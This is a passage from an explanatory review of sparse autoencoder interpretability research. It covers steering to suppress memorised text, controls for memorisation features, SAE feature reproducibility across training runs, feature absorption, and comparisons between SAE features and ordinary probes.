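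Steering also made the model's output substantially worse. The researchers asked the model to paraphrase 50 sentences from news articles and measured the results' similarity to human paraphrases with BERTScore and METEOR. They also measured perplexity with GPT-2 and divided it by the perplexity without steering, so a higher ratio means less natural text.

| Steered layer | BERTScore | METEOR | Perplexity ratio |
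|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 33.6 | 1 |
| 31 | 50.3 | 21.9 | 1.79 |
| 20 | 46.0 | 17.6 | 1.80 |
| 9 | 42.2 | 13.9 | 2.17 |

Even in layer 31, METEOR fell by about a third. These averages include weak steering, which did little to reduce memorised text. If the strengths were spread evenly and the weaker half did little harm, the stronger half must have done roughly twice the average damage. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of minimal degradation.

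The best evidence that steering did more than damage the model comes from five tests of reasoning and general knowledge. Steering in layer 31 left scores close to normal on all five, even at high strengths. But these tests need only short answers, whereas reciting an opening takes dozens of correct words in a row, and one wrong word can change those that follow. Mild damage would therefore affect the openings first.

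More selective steering raises perplexity less, but still raises it. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, learned one direction to detect likely memorised tokens and another to correct them, without an SAE, and intervened only when the detector exceeded a threshold. In Pythia 6.9B, this cut the share of test passages that the model reproduced from 89.3 to 7.0 per cent, but raised perplexity on other text by half. In much smaller models, memorisation was zero whether they used the threshold or steered every token, but perplexity was 2.4 to 4.1 points lower with the threshold.

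### Memorised hardware designs

In *CircuitGuard*, Mashnoor, Akyash and colleagues (2025) chose features by comparing activations rather than at random. They worked with register-transfer level (RTL) code, which engineers use to describe digital circuits. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own designs might not want the model to reproduce them for others.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 open-source modules and marked 300 of them as "proprietary" to stand in for a company's secrets. The marked modules included cryptographic cores and specialised accelerators, while the other 1,700 were mostly common parts such as adders and simple controllers. Another 100 modules stayed out of the fine-tuning. The researchers trained SAEs on the model's hidden states, then ran the model on 200 inputs, 100 of them marked and 100 held out. They scored each feature by

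Δ = |mean activation on marked modules − mean activation on held-out modules|

and called it "memorization-critical" if Δ exceeded a threshold. This selected 275 features in layers 18 to 28, or about 0.15 per cent of the total, though a later passage gives the number as 1,552.

Suppressing a feature meant multiplying its activation by 1 minus the steering strength. A feature with an activation of 5 drops to 2 at a strength of 0.6 and to −2 at 1.4, a value it could never have naturally. When 30 features were suppressed for sequential circuits, such as counters, the output's similarity to the original design stayed above 0.9 up to a strength of 0.6 but fell to 0.4 at 1.4. In five of the six settings listed, changing the output by 80 per cent or more required a strength above 1. With that much change, the quality score was 7.5 out of 10 in one setting for routing circuits and between 4.0 and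 6.1 in the other five settings, compared with an average of 7.4 for the fine-tuned model without steering.

At the settings used for the paper's quality comparison, 36 per cent of the steered model's designs worked correctly, compared with 42 per cent without steering and 24 per cent before fine-tuning. Steering removed a third of the gain from fine-tuning. The paper also reports that the features transfer to other types of circuit, but it gives the success rate as both 78 to 85 per cent and 12 to 15 per cent, so this result is unusable.

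It is unclear whether these features detect memorisation at all. The marked modules differ from the held-out ones because the model trained on them, but they may also differ in type, since Mashnoor and colleagues chose them for being sensitive. Two imaginary features show the problem:

| Feature responds to | Marked, trained on | Unmarked, trained on | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic code | 5 | 0 | 0 |
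| Any code from fine-tuning | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Both features have a Δ of 5, so CircuitGuard would select both. The 1,700 unmarked modules would distinguish them, but the comparison leaves those modules out. Testing on cryptographic modules that the model had not trained on would be another good check. The paper shows some features firing strongly on training code and hardly at all on held-out code, but it had selected features for this kind of difference.

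Suppressing a feature for cryptographic code would also make the output less like the original, so the steering results don't show that the feature is tied to memorisation. The researchers could have run the same inputs through Llama as it was before fine-tuning. If a feature was already more active on the marked modules, fine-tuning could not have caused that difference. Llama may also have seen some of these open-source modules, including the held-out ones, in its original training.

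### Controls for a memorisation feature

The most important control is to compare the same passage in two models, only one of which trained on it. Training changes features for many reasons, so the comparison also needs similar passages that neither model saw. The effect of training on the passage is then

effect = (T_in − B_in) − (T_out − B_out)

where T is the feature's average activation in the model that trained on the passages, B is its average in the other model, "in" means the inserted passages and "out" means the passages left out. Suppose a feature rises from 2 to 6 on the inserted passages and from 2 to 5 on the others. The effect is only 1, because most of the increase has nothing to do with seeing those particular passages. Both models would need the same SAE, and it would have to rebuild their hidden states about equally well. Otherwise, a difference in activation might come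 from the SAE.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, used probes to make this kind of double comparison. They measured how much information about the next token a probe could extract from each layer, and how much of it the model's own output step could use. Ordinary fine-tuning increased both amounts more for training examples than for others. Reinforcement learning designed to reveal training data mainly affected how much the output step could use. If training can change how a model uses its hidden states more than what they contain, a search for features that fire on memorised text could miss part of the effect.

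Rewording a passage's opening tests whether a feature responds to the memorised text or to its subject. If small changes to the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* stop the model from reproducing the next sentence, a memorisation feature should weaken, but a feature for Jane Austen should not. Some reworded openings will still make the model reproduce the passage, as they did for Huang and colleagues, and the memorisation feature should stay active on those. Slonski reworded speeches, but placed five other reworded versions before them in the prompt. The model could then copy from the prompt, which lowers the detector's score even when the wording is exact.

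The third control is unmemorised text of the same style and familiarity. Another speech matches the Gettysburg Address in style but not in fame, so a less quoted passage from an equally famous speech would be better. Using it would also help exclude features that fire because the SAE itself has stored a common sequence of words.

It would be useful to apply these controls to individual tokens, since a model can predict much of a memorised passage without having seen it. Zhang and colleagues score each token by

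ω = log p_target − log p_reference

where the two probabilities come from the model under study and from a similar model with less exposure to the passage. In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models expect "is", so its score is near zero, but only a model that has seen the number will expect its digits. Using pairs of models that differed in which test sequences they trained on, they checked whether the score finds the tokens that benefit most from training. Scores from one pair of Pythia models identified these tokens in a larger pair with an AUROC of 0.95, while the model's confidence alone scored 0.48, no better than chance. A memorisation feature should fire mainly on the digits.

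A limited search found no SAE study, from 2026 or earlier, that uses these controls to test a memorisation feature, but suitable models already exist. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) released pairs of open models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. Both models in a pair were trained on the same large body of text, but one was also trained on inserted book passages, biographies and test questions. The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The passages come from both popular and unpopular books, which helps with matching for familiarity, and for some sentences the researchers inserted only one of two paraphrases. A memorisation feature should become more active as the number of copies rises, stay inactive in the model trained without the inserted text, and respond less to the paraphrase they left out.

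## How much the features depend on the autoencoder

Like most researchers looking for fact-related features, Ferrando and colleagues found their known-name and unknown-name features in published SAE dictionaries. Retraining the same SAE from different random starting values might reproduce the known-name feature, split it into several features, or fail to produce it. A feature that disappears on retraining may reflect the dictionary more than the model.

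### Training the same SAE again

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 features each on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. The SAEs saw the same text in the same order and differed only in the random seed that sets the initial weights. Paulo and Belrose then used a matching algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other. They counted a pair as the same feature if matching on encoder directions and matching on decoder directions both produced that pair, and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both directions.

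By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent. In a set of nine Pythia SAEs, about 35 per cent of each SAE's features had no match in the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were easy to label, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that another training run would find the same feature.

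Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and gave each feature in one of them a reappearance rate:

p = (number of other SAEs with a matching feature) / 95

Here a match requires only a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between decoder directions. They called a feature stable if p was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. The table compares types of SAE on this layer, all with 16,384 features and about 60 active at a time. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

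| SAE type | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The SAEs that rebuild hidden states most accurately are the least repeatable. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK ones. If the GPT-2 results carry over to larger models, features from Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) should be somewhat more repeatable than features from Llama Scope or Qwen-Scope, both trained with TopK. However, Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow, and the public dictionaries often have far more than 16,384 features.

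The unstable features seem to matter less to the model. They fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and their labels more often described fragments of words. Removing unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The two name features in Gemma 2 2B fire on 0.5 to 0.6 per cent of web tokens, so by frequency they look more like the stable group. A feature for one film or one author would fire far less often, so we should be more doubtful that it would reappear. Frequency is only a rough guide to stability, so it would be better to train several SAEs on the same layer of Gemma, search each for name features, and compare the results.

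A feature can also fail to reappear even when a new SAE describes the same part of the hidden state. Suppose one SAE learns three features along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no feature in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so none of them match. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The unstable features in each SAE occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the space they occupied was similar from one SAE to the next. They do not claim that this explains every unstable feature. In cases where it does, the shared space is more likely to be a part of the model than any single feature in it, and researchers should ablate the related features together.

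Ferrando and colleagues also found name features like these in Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs from a different research group, so the distinction between known and unknown names is unlikely to be an artefact of one SAE. Agreement between layers of Gemma 2 is weaker evidence of this, because Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same random seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope.

### What more training data changes

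More training makes SAEs more repeatable, but only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable TopK features fell, then levelled off at about 8 per cent by 10 billion tokens.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared repeatability with performance on standard tests. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and used Paulo and Belrose's criterion to match the features to those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, the table gives the share of features that had a match.

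| Training tokens | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

Repeatability was still rising at 50 million tokens, when several measures of performance were already close to the reference. One ReLU SAE scored slightly higher on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed without changing others, after 5 million tokens (0.657) than after 500 million (0.641). Two dictionaries can therefore do about equally well on a test of factual knowledge with mostly different features, so a dictionary's good score is weak evidence that a particular feature would reappear.

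These figures may overstate how much two SAEs would overlap if they started from different random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both SAEs had started from the same random weights. The study also doesn't establish how closely the features of two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens would match.

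### When a Paris feature replaces a capital-city feature

Even a feature that reappears in every run may fail to fire on text that fits its label. One cause is absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) traced to the sparsity penalty. Absorption occurs when one concept always appears with another, as "Paris" always appears with "capital city" in a model that represents Paris as a capital.

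Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state represents being a capital city, and the second represents whatever is specific to Paris. Lima is then at (1, 0) and Paris is at (1, 1). The obvious dictionary has a capital-city feature with direction (1, 0) and a Paris feature with direction (0, 1). Both must fire to rebuild Paris, which adds 2λ to the loss, where λ is the penalty for each active feature. If the Paris feature instead has direction (0.71, 0.71), it can rebuild Paris by itself by firing at 1.41, which adds only λ. The capital-city feature can be inactive on Paris if its encoder direction is (1, −1), which gives 1 for Lima and 0 for Paris. Both dictionaries rebuild both cities almost exactly, but the second has a lower loss, even though its "capital city" feature fires only on capitals other than Paris.

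Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with spelling, where the right answer is always known. A Gemma Scope feature in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", which has its own feature. When they ablated the "short" feature, the model became much less able to name the word's first letter. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature before ablating it, so the "short" feature had been supplying that information. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

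Names fit the pattern well, because a name that the model knows is always a known name. Suppose a known-name feature fires on 90 of 100 known cities and 10 of 100 unknown ones:

s = 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80

In a larger dictionary, 30 of the best-known cities might have their own features and no longer activate the general one. It would then fire on only 60 known cities:

s = 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50

The separation score has fallen although the model has not changed, so a researcher might now choose a different feature. Ablating the known-name feature on "Paris" would also have no effect, even if the model was using the information that the name is known.

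Ordinary feature splitting can be just as misleading. If the known-name feature splits into separate features for players, films, cities and songs, each might score 0.80 on its own type and zero on the rest. Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across the four types, so they would reject all four. Chanin and colleagues detect splits by fitting a probe to the best feature, then to the best two, and so on, and checking whether each addition makes the probe clearly more accurate. The same method would detect a split in the known-name feature.

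It is unclear how much absorption affects the published name features. Rare names are unlikely to have their own features, so absorption should harm the known-name feature more than the unknown-name one. But Che and Li found that the known-name feature was better at separating known from unknown names. This suggests that absorption is not severe, although the two features could differ for other reasons. A simple way to check is to list the known names that do not activate the known-name feature. If absorption is responsible, many of them should be very famous.

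### Adding a detail to the prompt

A feature that represents a property of a thing should stay active when the prompt describes the thing more fully. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this by adding up to five adjectives to 200 nouns, as in "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". They compared the features active at the noun and calculated

R = (features active without the adjectives but not with them) / (features active without the adjectives)

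If 40 features fire on "shovel" alone and 12 of them stop firing on "yellow shovel", R is 12/40, or 0.3. In most cases R was between 0.2 and 0.6, and it rose with the number of adjectives. The pattern was broadly similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

A TopK SAE will inevitably lose some features, but SAEs without a fixed limit on active features lost some too. Absorption might explain this if "yellow shovel" activated a more specific feature, but Bolik and colleagues found similar losses in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption. Many of the missing features had been active in earlier layers, and at the noun their pre-activations were usually near zero rather than strongly negative. The model may therefore have used the information earlier, in which case a feature's absence at one token and layer does not mean the model never represented the property.

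The experiment used everyday nouns, so it only suggests a possible problem for research on recall. Much of the evidence about names comes from short sentences with a fixed form. A known-name feature that fires on "the movie 12 Angry Men" should also fire on "the 1957 courtroom movie 12 Angry Men". This would be easy to test across thousands of names. If the feature often failed to fire on the longer version, its separation score would apply only to the sentences used to find it.

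### Common word sequences

A feature may also fire on a famous name because the name is a common sequence of words. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) ran GPT-2 small on each token in its vocabulary by itself. In a public SAE for layer 8, 76 per cent of the features fired on at least one of these tokens. They also estimate that almost 70 per cent of the SAE's features help rebuild common two-token sequences.

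The training data partly explains this, because an SAE minimises its average error over billions of tokens, and some short sequences occur millions of times more often than others. A feature that accurately reconstructs the hidden state at the end of "New York" therefore reduces the loss far more often than one for an obscure town. The model also contributes, because in GPT-2 small the last three tokens are usually enough to determine most of the hidden state.

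"Michael Jordan" is both a common sequence and the name of a person the model knows facts about. A feature that fires on it could be there to reconstruct a frequent pair of tokens, whether or not the model uses the feature to recall anything. This is a serious concern for features that seem to represent one person or place. It is less serious for the general known-name feature, because a feature for one word pair could not fire on thousands of players, films, cities and songs. But a feature for familiar sequences in general could fire on all of them, much as the GPT-2 neuron for familiar pairs responded to "ice cream" and "fossil fuels". Ferrando and colleagues' filter for very frequent features might not exclude such a feature. Common phrases that do not name anything would be a useful control.

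Dooms and Wilhelm changed the SAE to reduce the problem. They added a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary:

x̂ = a(x)W_dec + b_dec + v_t

where v_t is the vector for the current token, t. The features then need to account only for what the context adds. With this change, fewer than 5 per cent of the features fired on any single token, and the SAEs needed about a quarter fewer active features for the same accuracy. A two-token name would still need a feature, because the added vector covers only the last token.

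Spelling causes a related problem in Llama 3.1 8B. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to repeat Anthropic's best-known SAE results using Llama Scope, with some success. A coffee feature in layer 18 fired on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the drink the model named as its favourite from a margarita to coffee.

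Other features did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", also fired on "coffin", apparently because both words begin with the token "coff". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed this feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled "Morocco" fired on other words containing "mor". Someone studying what Llama knows about Morocco could easily have mistaken this for a feature about the country, and steering might not have exposed the mistake if every test prompt was about Morocco.

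Ronge and colleagues also found that the effects of steering depended heavily on the layer, strength and context. They examined a small number of features, so their study doesn't show how common such failures are. The failures are still a good reason to test a feature on related concepts and on words that look like the concept but mean something else.

### SAE features compared with ordinary probes

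SAE features have little advantage over simpler tools for detecting a property that a researcher can already label. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared them on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. Some of the tasks required factual knowledge, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball. For the SAE method, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. They compared this with five standard classifiers that used the hidden state directly.

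If a researcher tries enough SAEs, one will probably beat the alternatives on some task by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on separate validation data and measured only that method on the test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average AUROC. Including them made no difference on average with small training sets or uneven numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, where a short list of meaningful features might have helped.

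The SAE probes often did worse when the test examples differed from the training examples. In one case, the researchers trained probes to detect the phrase "living room" in English and tested them on text in another language. The SAE probe used eight features, including one for mentions of living rooms and another for scientific equipment. Keeping only the feature that a language model judged most relevant raised the AUROC by 0.024, so some of the other features evidently reflected chance patterns in the training data.

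Given these results, a probe is the first method to try for anyone who only wants to detect whether a model recognises a name. Vicentino's comparison on Qwen is weak evidence for the same conclusion. The hidden states may still contain the features, and the model may still use them.

### Using features as hypotheses

The best argument for SAEs is that they can suggest distinctions nobody has thought to label. A researcher must suspect that the model distinguishes known names before training a probe for them, but might notice a known-name feature just by browsing a dictionary. Similarly, the awards feature that Kazei found pointed to a pattern in the wrong answers that a probe's accuracy would not have revealed.

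Several researchers describe SAEs in this more modest way. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up hidden states, not as a complete list of the features a model uses. Ronge and colleagues note that Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic treat automatic labels as hypotheses about what features represent. If features are only hypotheses, poor repeatability matters less, because a revealing feature from one training run is enough as long as other methods can test the idea, as Che and Li did for familiarity with their dense direction.

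SAEs may not be uniquely good at suggesting hypotheses, either. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find spurious patterns and poor-quality data in their datasets, then found that simple methods without an SAE could give similar results. Those methods started with labelled data, so the result is weaker evidence against using SAEs to explore a model without a specific question in mind.

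Anthropic did much to popularise SAEs, but Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding models by dividing them into interpretable components. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar shift away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

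These decisions are not direct evidence against any particular recall feature. Lindsey's reasons include the growing need to investigate real incidents, which would be pressing even if SAEs worked perfectly. But two of the main developers of these tools no longer prioritise a complete account of how models work, so neither seems likely to produce a full catalogue of the features behind factual recall soon.
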